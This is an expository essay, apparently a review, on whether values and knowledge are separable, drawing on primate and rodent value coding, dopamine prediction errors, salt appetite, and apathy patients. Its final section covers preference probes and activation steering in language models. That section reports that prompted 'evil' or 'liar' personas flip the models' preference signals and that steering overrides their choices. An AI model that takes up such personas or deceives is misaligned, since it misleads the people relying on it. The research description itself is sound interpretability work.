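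Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, found separate signals for value and choice in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw an offer of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 drops of juice. To accept, it had to keep its eyes on a point for four seconds (one monkey) or 6.5 seconds (the other), and to refuse, it looked away. The team recorded 68 neurons or small clusters in one monkey and 342 in the other. Most mixtures of signals in individual neurons looked random, with no sign that neurons specialised. Across the whole population, one dimension of activity reflected the size of the offer, whether or not the monkey accepted it. A second reflected the decision, whatever the size of the offer, and a third reflected the reward the monkey now expected, which was zero if it had refused.

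Those dimensions separate value from choice, not values from a world-model. The researchers also read the dimensions without trying to change them one at a time. After an offer, they found no activity that predicted whether the monkey would accept it, which counts against the view that these neurons drive the choice. They suggest that the neurons may help a monkey decide whether to stick with a choice it has already made.

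Elston and Wallis (2025) studied value and task state together in *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*. Two monkeys saw a cue for state A or state B and then chose between pictures whose value depended on the state. In state A, for example, a picture of a lollipop earned four drops of juice and a picture of a postbox earned one, and in state B the amounts were reversed. The monkeys chose correctly at least 93% of the time. Neurons in the hippocampus signalled the state when the cue appeared, and neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex signalled it later, when the monkey had to choose.

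In both regions, the pictures' values lay in order along a line in the population's activity. The line pointed in a different direction in each state, even though four drops of juice are worth the same to a monkey in either one. The two directions were about 34 degrees apart in the hippocampus and about 77 in the orbitofrontal cortex (90 would mean they had nothing in common). If the signals are equally strong in both states, a decoder fitted to value in state A would pick up about four-fifths of the value signal in state B in the hippocampus, but only about a fifth in the orbitofrontal cortex.

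This is unlike the two invented neurons, whose sum gives the value in every state. As Elston and Wallis note, it also counts against a common scale of value. Earlier studies did find a stable code, but they did not give the same picture conflicting values. An experimenter who altered this region's value signal in state A might barely affect it in state B, so values were not stored independently of the map. The map did not depend on the values in the same way, because the hippocampus signalled the state before the monkey had seen any pictures to choose between.

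## Dopamine as a teaching signal for values and for facts

The experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex mostly concern where a trained animal stores what it has learned. They do not show whether values and facts are separable in training, because a brain could store the two in different places and still learn both through one process. Much of the evidence on this question comes from studies of dopamine, a chemical that some midbrain neurons release into many other brain regions.

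### The reward prediction error

When a monkey unexpectedly gets juice, most of its dopamine neurons fire in a burst. If a light always comes before the juice, the burst gradually moves to the light, and the neurons stop responding to the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, they briefly fire less than usual. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague pointed out that this closely matches an error signal computer scientists were already using in reinforcement learning. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) write in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that the pattern is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Even in the original experiments, though, only 55 to 80% of the neurons fitted it.

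The signal is the *reward prediction error*, δ, the same kind of error that corrects the stored numbers of the agent with cached action values:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s and s′ are the animal's situations at one moment and the next, r is any reward that arrives in between, and V is the animal's value function. As before, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how far each error moves the estimate:

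V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose the juice is worth 10, α is 0.2, γ is 1, and the animal has learned to value the light at 4. The juice arrives and nothing follows it, so the error is 10 + 0 − 4 = 6, and the value of the light rises to 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2. On the next trial, the light causes an error of 5.2, because the animal could not predict it, and the juice causes an error of 4.8. Once the light's value reaches 10, the light causes an error of 10 and the juice causes none. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −10.

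These errors also seem to cause learning. A rat that already knows that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone later added to the light, because the food is no surprise. Psychologists call this *blocking*. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that overcame blocking. Researchers made rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to light and activated them through an optical fibre when the food came, and the rats then learned about the tone. In another experiment, researchers silenced dopamine neurons while rats received exactly the food they expected, and the cues for that food lost some of their effect.

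On this account, dopamine teaches an animal how much reward to expect after the tone, but not that the tone leads to grape juice in particular. The brain would need some other way to learn facts, so an experimenter could in principle disrupt one kind of learning without affecting the other.

### Errors about sounds that predict nothing of value

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, tested whether dopamine signals prediction errors when there is no reward to predict. Their procedure was sensory preconditioning, which Jones and colleagues had used to show that rats need the orbitofrontal cortex to infer a cue's value. In the first phase, 14 rats heard sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, 12 times per pair, without food. In the second, B was followed by sugar pellets and D by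 nothing. In the third, the rats heard A and C alone. A fluorescent sensor tracked dopamine in two parts of the striatum throughout.

Every sound in the first phase initially produced a peak of dopamine, and the peaks shrank with repetition. Novelty alone could explain that, but the peaks for B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further than those for A and C. The formula above doesn't allow for this, because with no reward in the task, r, every V and every error should be zero.

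The team ran two controls with new rats. For five rats, they reversed the order of the sounds after training, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned at once, although these sounds were no newer than before, and the responses to A and C fell slightly. For six other rats, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. Each still came second, but after the wrong sound, and the dopamine response rose. This rise took up to three seconds, perhaps because the rats needed time to tell that the sound wasn't the one they expected.

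When B began to predict food, the same recording sites showed ordinary reward prediction errors.

In the third phase, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex again disrupted only the inference: the rats no longer searched for food more during A than during C, but they still preferred B to D. It also reduced the dopamine response to A in the nucleus accumbens, the lower front part of the striatum, without affecting the response to any other sound. So dopamine seems to depend on the orbitofrontal cortex when a cue's value is inferred, but not when it is cached. However, in the six control rats the dopamine response to A was no larger than the response to C, even though these rats searched for food more during A and earlier recordings from dopamine neurons had found a difference. The team had also excluded seven of its 21 rats for not learning well enough about B and D, so this part of the study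 is based on few animals.

### Teaching a fact without making a cue valuable

Recordings can't show that dopamine causes learning, so in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) stimulated dopamine neurons in rats. The rats first learned that cue A came before cue X. The team then presented a new cue, C, together with A, and stimulated the neurons for one second as X began. They did the same with another new cue, D, except that the stimulation came two or three minutes later, too late to help the rats learn. Finally, they presented X before food.

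The rats later searched for food more during C than during D, so the well-timed dopamine had apparently taught them that C leads to X. But when they could press levers to produce C or D, they pressed equally little for both. They did press for X, which had come directly before food. They had learned a fact about C without coming to value C itself.

In a second experiment, dopamine during the pairing of A and B made rats less likely to search for food when they later heard A. Dozens of extra pairings have the same effect without any stimulation, probably because rats come to treat "B after A" as a different event from B alone. If dopamine had simply added value to A, the rats should have searched more. In a third experiment, a cue came before a dopamine burst on 280 trials. Rats learned the rules of that task faster than controls did, but didn't work any harder for the cue.

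Dopamine may also drive an animal's responses directly, apart from teaching it anything, as Hennig, Burrell and colleagues argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026). Sharpe and colleagues checked for this in the third experiment by omitting the stimulation on half of the final trials, and the rats did just as well without it.

Each group had between 6 and 14 rats, which makes it hard to show that an effect is absent. Dopamine also sometimes does affect what an animal values. The rats in the first experiment would press a lever to have their dopamine neurons stimulated, and other researchers have made a cue that animals will work for by repeatedly pairing it with dopamine when nothing else was happening. What an animal learns from dopamine seems to depend on how long the signal lasts and what the animal is experiencing at the time.

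Dopamine neurons may signal not only that something was unexpected but also some information about what it was. Other brain regions would then have less to work out themselves. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) gave rats grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid, which the rats liked equally, and sometimes switched the flavour without warning. Individual neurons fired more after a switch, whichever the new flavour was. The pattern across 30 neurons revealed the flavour, but only for the first trials after the switch, while the new flavour was still a surprise. Scans of the human midbrain gave a similar result for sweet and savoury food smells. However, the 30 neurons came from seven rats, so no single rat had the whole pattern, and the study didn't test whether other regions use this information.

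### A signal for repeating actions

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, appears to signal a different kind of error. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) taught mice to go left or right depending on whether a cluster of tones was mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. It hardly responded to the sounds themselves or to changes in the size of the reward. The response to movement shrank as the mouse learned which way to go, and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound.

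This is consistent with an *action prediction error*, the difference between what an animal does and how strongly it expected to do it. If a mouse expects to go left after low tones with 80% probability, its error when it does so is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The error strengthens the link between low tones and going left, whether or not a reward follows. When the team stimulated dopamine in the tail as mice chose, the mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice, but they neither sought out nor avoided the stimulation itself.

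A learner with only action errors would keep repeating whatever it happened to do first, and in the team's simulation it never learned the task. A simulated learner with both action errors and reward errors did better than one with only reward errors, and in one version of the model the action system gradually took over. The mice seemed to change in the same way, since silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training but a larger one once the mice were choosing correctly about 65% of the time.

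This could explain habits like those of Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice. Reward first selects an action, repetition then stores it, and later changes in reward don't alter it. The result is an amortised policy that reflects old goals, even though the signal that finished training it was unrelated to reward.

However, Greenstreet and colleagues also saw dopamine responses to threats in the same place and in the same mice, which other laboratories regard as the main signal there. These responses may come from a separate group of dopamine neurons. The team also left out eight mice in which dopamine at the intended site responded to reward, because nobody had found such responses in the tail before. The fibres may have missed the tail, since the area just in front of it does respond to reward. But excluding these mice makes the study somewhat less independent as evidence that dopamine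 in the tail doesn't respond to reward.

Dopamine seems to carry different mixtures of signals in different regions, rather than one signal throughout the brain. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, recorded dopamine in four regions at once in seven mice and modelled it as a weighted sum of reward prediction error and the physical intensity of the stimulus. Reward prediction error had more weight in two parts of the striatum, and intensity had more in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala.

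### Could these still be reward errors?

The responses to A and C shrank with practice, while the response to B grew once B predicted food. Costa and colleagues use this result to answer someone who thinks that dopamine signals only reward errors and explains the responses to A and C by broadening what counts as reward. Perhaps a new sound has value because it might be informative, or perhaps the rats had come to expect food after sounds in general. Costa and colleagues argue that the responses to A and C should then have grown too.

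*Salience*, or how much a stimulus stands out, explains many dopamine responses to events without reward. In Bouchard and colleagues' experiment, even an unpleasant puff of air raised dopamine in all four regions. But sound B is equally loud whether or not A comes first, so physical intensity can't explain why the response to B depended on A. Salience could explain this if it included unexpectedness, but then it would already include an error in predicting the sound.

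Another reply is that there are many reward errors instead of one. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*, propose that dopamine neurons draw on several parallel sets of predictions. This helps explain dopamine responses to a change of flavour, where there is a reward to predict. It doesn't help with two neutral sounds, because every one of these reward errors should still be zero.

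A small change to the formula avoids this problem. If r is 1 when a siren sounds and 0 otherwise, V becomes the number of sirens the animal expects. An unexpected siren then causes an error of 1, and a fully predicted one causes no error. If the animal did this for every event, it would learn something close to the successor representation, which consists of expected visit counts. Costa and colleagues think a model roughly like this might explain their results. The animal could then use the same rule to learn both what things are worth and which events follow others.

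Recent defences of the reward account mostly answer a different challenge, from a rival theory in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to its possible causes. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, gave mice extra rewards on top of those that followed a cue. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. Neither changed when another cue announced the extra rewards. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the study, concludes that dopamine does track reward prediction errors if one accounts for the animal's beliefs about the task.

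The other side has since replied in two papers. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) suggests that the mice may have treated the two cues as alike, which would have protected the original cue. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) found that dopamine responded to a cue after about 25 trials without the expected reward, but dipped at the missing reward only after about 107 such trials. In the standard model, the two responses should develop together.

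This dispute is about how animals learn which cues predict *reward*. Even if Qian and colleagues are right about that, dopamine could still signal errors about neutral sounds. Some leading supporters of the reward account already allow for more than the original theory did. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call that theory "probably too simple".

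### What a shared signal means for training

If dopamine drives learning about both facts and expected reward, a lasting disturbance to it may affect both, which makes it harder to train one without the other. But a shared signal needn't change both every time. In Sharpe and colleagues' first experiment, dopamine led rats to learn what followed cue C without making them more willing to work for C. This is fairly direct evidence that the two can be separated in training, at least for brief bursts of dopamine and the value of a single cue.

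A shared signal is also weak evidence about whether the brain stores values and facts separately. One training routine can adjust both a goal file and a map file, and dopamine could similarly change one set of connections when an animal learns where food is and another when it learns how much food to expect.

Most of these experiments concern a value function rather than values. Dopamine can teach a rat that a tone leads to food without making the food itself more attractive. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses a study which found that dopamine drives learning through a prediction error, not simply by changing how valuable the reward seems. So even if dopamine taught only expected reward, that would not make it a teaching signal for how much the rat likes food.

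## Cases where wanting changes and knowledge does not

An animal can start to want something it used to avoid without learning anything new about it. Bodily needs regularly cause such changes, so experimenters can use those needs to change what an animal wants without changing what it knows. If the animal then uses what it already knew to get what it now wants, its wants and its knowledge are at least partly separate in structure.

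### Rats that came to want a disgusting taste

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. Every so often, a sound played as a lever slid out of the wall, and the rat then got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. Sugar water followed a lever on the opposite wall, and nothing followed a third. The rats didn't have to press the levers to get the liquid. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to retreat from the salt lever, sometimes as far as the opposite wall.

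After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats overnight with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt. As far as anyone knew, the rats had never been short of salt before. The next day the salt lever came out without the salt water. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as they always had and still ignored the third. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the very salty water again since the test day.

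In this revaluation test, the outcome got better instead of worse, and the rats changed their behaviour before they had tasted the improvement. They must also have remembered what the lever led to, because otherwise they would have had no more reason to approach it than to approach the third lever.

The rats' values may not have changed, even though they avoided strong salt one day and sought it the next. They may always have favoured strong salt when short of sodium and disliked it otherwise, just as someone can want a coat in January but not in July without any change of values. If so, the injection changed a signal about the state of the rat's body, which is closer to information than to a value. The experiment therefore shows that a rat's want for a particular thing can change separately from its knowledge of how to find it, but not that anyone can replace what a rat ultimately favours.

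### What the rats must have stored

An agent with cached action values could not have done this, because its stored value for the lever would have stayed low until it tasted salt again and liked it.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed that bodily state adjusts the learned value each time an animal meets a cue. *Incentive salience* is their name for the resulting pull of the cue, which they also call "wanting", in quotation marks. Their model has two versions:

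Multiplying: Ṽ(s) = κr + γV(s′)

Adding: Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here Ṽ(s) is the pull of the cue, r is the reward the animal has learned to associate with it, and γV(s′) is the discounted value of what comes next. The number κ stands for the animal's bodily state. It equals 1 if the state is the same as during training and rises above 1 when the animal needs the reward more.

The multiplying version works for a hungry animal that finds a food cue more attractive than usual, but it fails for salt. Suppose r is −1.3, κ rises to 5, and nothing follows the salt. Multiplying gives −6.5, so a rat that needs salt more should avoid the lever even more. Adding ln κ gives −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3, so the rat should approach. Making κ negative would also turn a bad taste into a good one, but it would reverse the order of a set of tastes, so that the nastiest of three salt solutions became the best. Zhang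 and colleagues point out that real reversals usually don't change the order this way.

In both versions, the learned values stay the same while κ varies. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a "firewall" between motivation and learning, which comes close to claiming that the two are structurally separate. Their evidence includes recordings from the ventral pallidum, which many of the brain's reward signals pass through. Neurons there normally responded to a tone that came before sugar but not to one that came before strong salt. Once the rats lacked sodium, the neurons responded at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted salt in that state.

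The formulas are incomplete, because if a rat had stored only −1.3 for the lever, a lack of sodium should affect that lever no more than one that came before an electric shock. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each appetite its own κ, which applies to that appetite's rewards and their cues. This works only if the rat has also stored that the lever leads to salt. Robinson and Berridge agree that the change in wanting must draw on a memory of the taste.

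A more recent model, *Reward Bases*, includes this kind of knowledge by learning a separate estimate for each type of reward and weighting the estimates by bodily state. Suppose the lever predicts one unit of salt and no sugar. The rat avoids the lever if the weight on salt is −1 and approaches it if the weight rises to 2, but the prediction stays the same. The successor agent similarly stored its count of visits separately from the current rewards and multiplied the two.

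### Dopamine when the body lacks salt

Zhang and colleagues think that dopamine helps a bodily need make a cue more attractive. Robinson and Berridge looked for signs of this by counting neurons that contained Fos, a protein that marks recent activity. These counts don't measure dopamine, but they rose in several regions that release or receive it, most of all when rats both lacked sodium and saw the salt lever.

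Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of rats. When the rats lacked sodium, the taste of strong salt caused a burst of dopamine, even if they had never lacked sodium before. Their response to a cue for salt depended on earlier experience. *Parallels and Overlap*, a review by Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman (2018) that describes these experiments, reports that rats trained while short of sodium showed a dopamine response to the cue, but only when they were short of it again. Rats trained only while they had enough sodium showed no dopamine response to the cue, even when they were tested while short of sodium.

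So dopamine in the accumbens did not switch the way Robinson and Berridge's rats did. The two results come from different experiments, and perhaps the rats that gnawed the lever would have shown a dopamine response to it. Still, Cone and colleagues' result is some evidence against the view that dopamine makes a cue attractive as soon as the need arises. Food may be different. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that the dopamine response to a food cue fell once rats had eaten their fill, with no further training. Rats have often been full before, which might explain the difference.

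Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, found that midbrain dopamine neurons fired less than usual when a rat with enough sodium tasted salt, and much more than usual when the rat lacked sodium. But blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens left the rats' appetite for salt intact. They concluded that dopamine neurons detect the change in how salt tastes to the rat, but that the change starts elsewhere. The dopamine response also seems to fall as the need is met. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, gave sodium-depleted rats salt until they had replaced roughly what they had lost. The dopamine response then dropped sharply, just before the rats stopped showing signs of appetite.

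### A learning system and a steering system

An agent that acquires a new want doesn't always use what it already knows to satisfy it. Steven Byrnes's *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts the salt rats with rats that learned, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When these rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did favour the lever. The others knew how to get sugar water, but apparently had to learn from experience that it relieves thirst.

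Byrnes explains both results by dividing the brain into two systems. A *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, builds a world-model and makes predictions. A *steering subsystem*, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, responds to those predictions through largely innate circuits. The learning subsystem predicts both how good things will be overall and specific bodily events, such as salt arriving in the mouth. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, it predicted salt both before and after the injection. The steering subsystem responded negatively to that prediction when the rat had enough sodium and positively when it didn't.

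Byrnes suggests that predictions of bodily events fade quickly with time and intervening steps. The salt came as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap, so no prediction of drinking reached the steering subsystem when they were choosing. This fits an earlier finding by the psychologist Bernard Balleine that rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but mostly didn't open the flap to get the food.

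In a 1983 experiment that Byrnes also discusses, pressing a lever gave one group of rats access to salt water and another group access to plain water. Each group also sometimes got the other liquid without pressing the lever. When the experimenters made the rats crave salt, both groups pressed the lever more, and equally often. The craving made the rats more active without directing them to the action that would get salt. Their want and their knowledge were so separate that the rats failed to combine them.

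If Byrnes is right, the steering subsystem is the closest thing a brain has to a goal file, although it would hold the sources of an animal's wants rather than a list of everything it favours. Some of the evidence in Hsu and colleagues' review supports this. A small group of brainstem neurons can drive an appetite for salt in mice that don't need it. But damage to the central part of the amygdala disrupts salt intake, and Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem. The review also describes hunger neurons in the hypothalamus that become less active when a mouse merely sees food. Byrnes can say that these neurons receive a learned prediction, as his theory requires, but this still means that activity in the steering subsystem depends partly on what the animal has learned.

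The theory is also flexible enough to fit many results after the fact. Byrnes admits that the contrast between salt and sugar water could come from the delay, from a difference between the two needs, or from both. The salt rats might not have needed an innate rule. They may have been slightly short of salt at some point, enjoyed some faintly salty food, and generalised from that. Byrnes thinks this is less likely than an innate rule but worth testing.

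### Patients who lost their drive

Some people have lost much of their motivation after a brain injury but kept their intelligence. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man whose strokes had damaged the globus pallidus on both sides. This deep brain structure is part of a loop connecting the striatum and the cortex. KD had been outgoing and keen on music. After the strokes he lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. When he moved to a new flat, he never set up his music system, because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most days waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook. He wasn't depressed, and his IQ was normal.

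Adam and colleagues had KD watch a light change from red to amber to green, then look at a target as fast as possible. The reward shrank rapidly from a maximum of £1.50 after the light turned green, and looking too early cost 10p. Since an eye movement takes about a fifth of a second to start, anyone who wanted a large reward had to gamble and begin before the green light. Healthy volunteers made early responses on 42% of trials, and KD on 8%. In a second task, which had no penalties, the volunteers looked slightly faster towards whichever side was currently earning money, while KD looked equally fast towards both. This makes it less likely that he was only avoiding risk in the first task.

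An hour after one dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, KD's eye movements were faster towards the rewarded side. His early responses on the traffic-light task rose from 14% to 43% over the session. Both effects largely disappeared when he spent four weeks off medication. This suggests that he had not simply learned how to do the tasks, although practice did make his eye movements faster overall. A second drug, ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, restored the effects. He became more talkative and found a job.

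KD's performance changed along with his motivation, even though his intelligence seems to have stayed the same. Before treatment he earned 14p per trial, against an average of 18p for the volunteers. On ropinirole he earned 27p, as much as the best of them. If capability is what someone can do when he is motivated, KD probably had much of this ability all along, and the first test underestimated it. A test score always depends partly on how much the person cares about doing well. KD may have scored normally on the IQ test partly because an examiner kept asking him questions, which nobody did when he was at home with his unopened music system.

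KD also lost drive, but as far as anyone could tell, he did not come to favour different things. He may still have preferred music to silence, but not enough to act on it. Nobody tested this by asking him to choose between outcomes that took equal effort.

### Drive and planning

KD's case is at most half of a double dissociation. The other half would be someone who kept their drive but lost some ability. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker whose circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a 15-day coma, he didn't speak or do anything unless someone prompted him, and he described his mind as completely empty. Levodopa didn't help. Three years later he was choosing films, going shopping and dreaming again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference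 improved by about 75% between the second and third years, but he still couldn't plan anything complicated without help.

Riveros and colleagues describe LD's mental deficits as stable apart from slight gains, but some gains were fairly large. Asked to list words beginning with a given letter, he managed 3 at 15 months and 9 at three years, against about 16 for healthy people. His injuries were also widespread, with damage to the striatum and pallidum, reduced blood flow in the frontal lobes and shrinkage of the hippocampus, so it is hard to attribute either his mental deficits or his loss of drive to one place. Riveros and colleagues think his drive recovered because the ventral (lower) part of the striatum had largely survived.

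They support this with earlier patients whose damage was more limited. One had lost tissue in the ventral pallidum on both sides and had a disorder of behaviour without any trouble planning. Another had damage to the upper part of the pallidum, and had trouble planning but no loss of drive. A third, with damage to the ventral pallidum after a methadone overdose, became severely depressed but did well on tests of thinking. The first two come close to a double dissociation, but they are single patients examined by different doctors. They also separate drive from planning, which is different from separating values from capabilities, because people can have plenty of drive or none whether their values are good or bad.

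Someone can also have drive and intelligence and still act against their own interests. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, an accountant who had lost tissue in the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes during surgery to remove a tumour. His intelligence remained well above average, but he lost several jobs, went bankrupt, divorced twice, and could take hours to decide where to have dinner. If his choices show what he valued, his values had changed a great deal while his intelligence had barely changed. But he may have wanted the same things as before, such as a steady job, and lost the ability to base his decisions on those wants.

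Addiction raises a similar doubt about inferring values from behaviour. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, argues that the "wanting" a cue triggers can differ from what a person wants on reflection. An addict may feel a powerful pull towards a drug despite having decided to give it up and no longer expecting to enjoy it much. The pull has changed without a change in the person's considered goals. The salt-starved rats may have been responding to such a pull when they gnawed a metal lever that contained no salt.

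## Preference signals inside language models

Robinson and Berridge used an injection to make rats want salt without teaching them anything new about levers. A sentence in the prompt can do much the same to a language model. After reading "you adore cheese", a model picks tasks about cheese more often, although it has learned nothing new about cheese or the tasks. If the network scores how favourable an option is separately from representing what the option is, an experimenter should be able to find that score and change it without changing the representation. Doing so would be evidence that values and world-model are structurally separable.

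### A score that predicts choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, searched for such a score in Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. (The number before the B is the number of weights in billions.) They repeatedly gave each model two tasks and asked it to complete one. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, short stories and requests for help with fraud. From the choices, the team worked out a *utility* for each task, a number that is higher the more reliably the model picks that task over others. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the network's activations just after it had read the task:

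predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each x is one activation, and training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights together define a *direction*, because the prediction rises fastest when the activations change in proportion to them. On tasks not used in training, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the team left whole topics out of training, the correlations for those topics were 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

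The probe might have done this by recognising kinds of task. If a model likes writing stories, a probe that detects stories will seem to detect liking. To check, the team trained a second probe on a *text encoder*, a separate network that represents what a text is about and makes no choices. This second probe did worse. A better check keeps the task the same and changes what the model favours. The team gave the models a ten-sentence biography to act out and edited one sentence so that the character found TED talks on AI either fascinating or painfully dull. They ranked 50 tasks by how much the edit changed their scores. The task that matched the edited sentence came first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

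Gilg and colleagues also steered with this direction, adding it to the activations for one task's words and subtracting it from the other's. In Gemma, the chance of choosing a given task went from about 1% when they pushed its score down to about 99% when they pushed it up. A random direction of the same size had no effect. (They settled on the range of strengths partly after seeing the results, so the extremes are exploratory.)

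As with the edits to Mini and colleagues' maze network, the steering might have changed how Gemma represented a task's content rather than how strongly it favoured the task. But Gemma then did the task it had chosen, which would have been difficult if the steering had scrambled that representation. The score and the represented content therefore seem at least partly separate.

### One score, several personas

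When a prompt tells the model to play a man who enjoys cruelty, its choices change a great deal, and in Gemma the score changes with them. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, supplied an answer that complied with each, and read the score at the end of the answer. The harmless versions scored 4.52 higher on average for the default assistant, but the harmful versions scored 1.15 higher for the evil persona. The text-encoder probe still scored the harmless versions higher. The gap shrank towards zero but didn't reverse in Qwen, or in Gemma when the team read the score after the request instead of the answer.

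The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, yet a probe trained only on the assistant predicted them weakly but with the right sign (0.24). In all 42 pairings of seven personas, a probe trained on one persona predicted another's preferences better than the first persona's own preferences did. The preference signal is only partly shared, however. Among the six personas other than the assistant, a probe's predictions were closer to the preferences of the persona it was trained on (0.67 on average) than to those of the persona it was applied to (0.43).

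Steering with the assistant's direction shifted the choices of every persona the team tried, on average from about 5% to 95%. It could make the evil persona choose a helpful task, so the direction doesn't just make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

If two personas use the same score, the score can't be what makes their values differ. It represents the persona's evaluation of the task at hand, much as some orbitofrontal neurons track what an offer is worth. Whatever makes cruelty score high for one persona and low for another must come earlier in the computation. An experimenter who raises the score of one task overrides the persona's values in that case without changing them.

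Sharing may also depend on how the model acquired the persona. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it. The training barely changed its results on two standard tests, but neither persona's probe worked on the other. The correlation was −0.10 for the assistant's probe on the sadist and 0.05 for the sadist's probe on the assistant. In the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, a probe did transfer to characters that other researchers had trained into the weights, including a malicious one. It is unclear whether model size, training method or the kind of character explains the difference.

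### What is good and what is true

The probe's score for liking tends to be higher for true statements than for false ones, even though the probe learned only from choices between tasks. Gilg and colleagues tested this with 500 true and 500 false everyday claims that both models, Gemma and Qwen, reliably judge correctly. They either asked the model to state the claim or presented the claim as the model's own answer. The average gap between true and false claims was about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random true claim outscores a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

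A state that both registered the truth of a claim and moved the model to act would be close to what Altham called a besire. Another prompt suggests a more ordinary explanation. When it made Gemma a compulsive liar, the gap reversed, from 1.9 to −1.84. A liar still has to keep track of the facts in order to lie, so the direction probably doesn't encode truth as such. It may encode something like "this is the right thing to say", which for an honest assistant nearly always means something true. This reversal is weaker evidence than the one with harmful requests, because the text-encoder probe also reversed when a prompt demanded lies.

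Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap when they studied the judgments that models state. A single direction, which they call the *Valence-Assent Axis*, encoded both how good something is and whether the model agrees with a factual claim. When they intervened on this direction, the models constructed reasons to fit the altered verdict, even when doing so made them less accurate. Using the direction to change what a model favours could also change what it asserts.

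Language models can also mix up different kinds of value. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 68 sentences about 17 acts, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, with varying numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of the grammar didn't depend on how moral the act was, but many models' ratings did. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of a faultless sentence about someone abandoning their children at a rest stop −3.77, and that of one about paying for clean water 9.29. Other sentences placed the acts near an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch. The same model's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act and at no more than 0.3 with the object's price.

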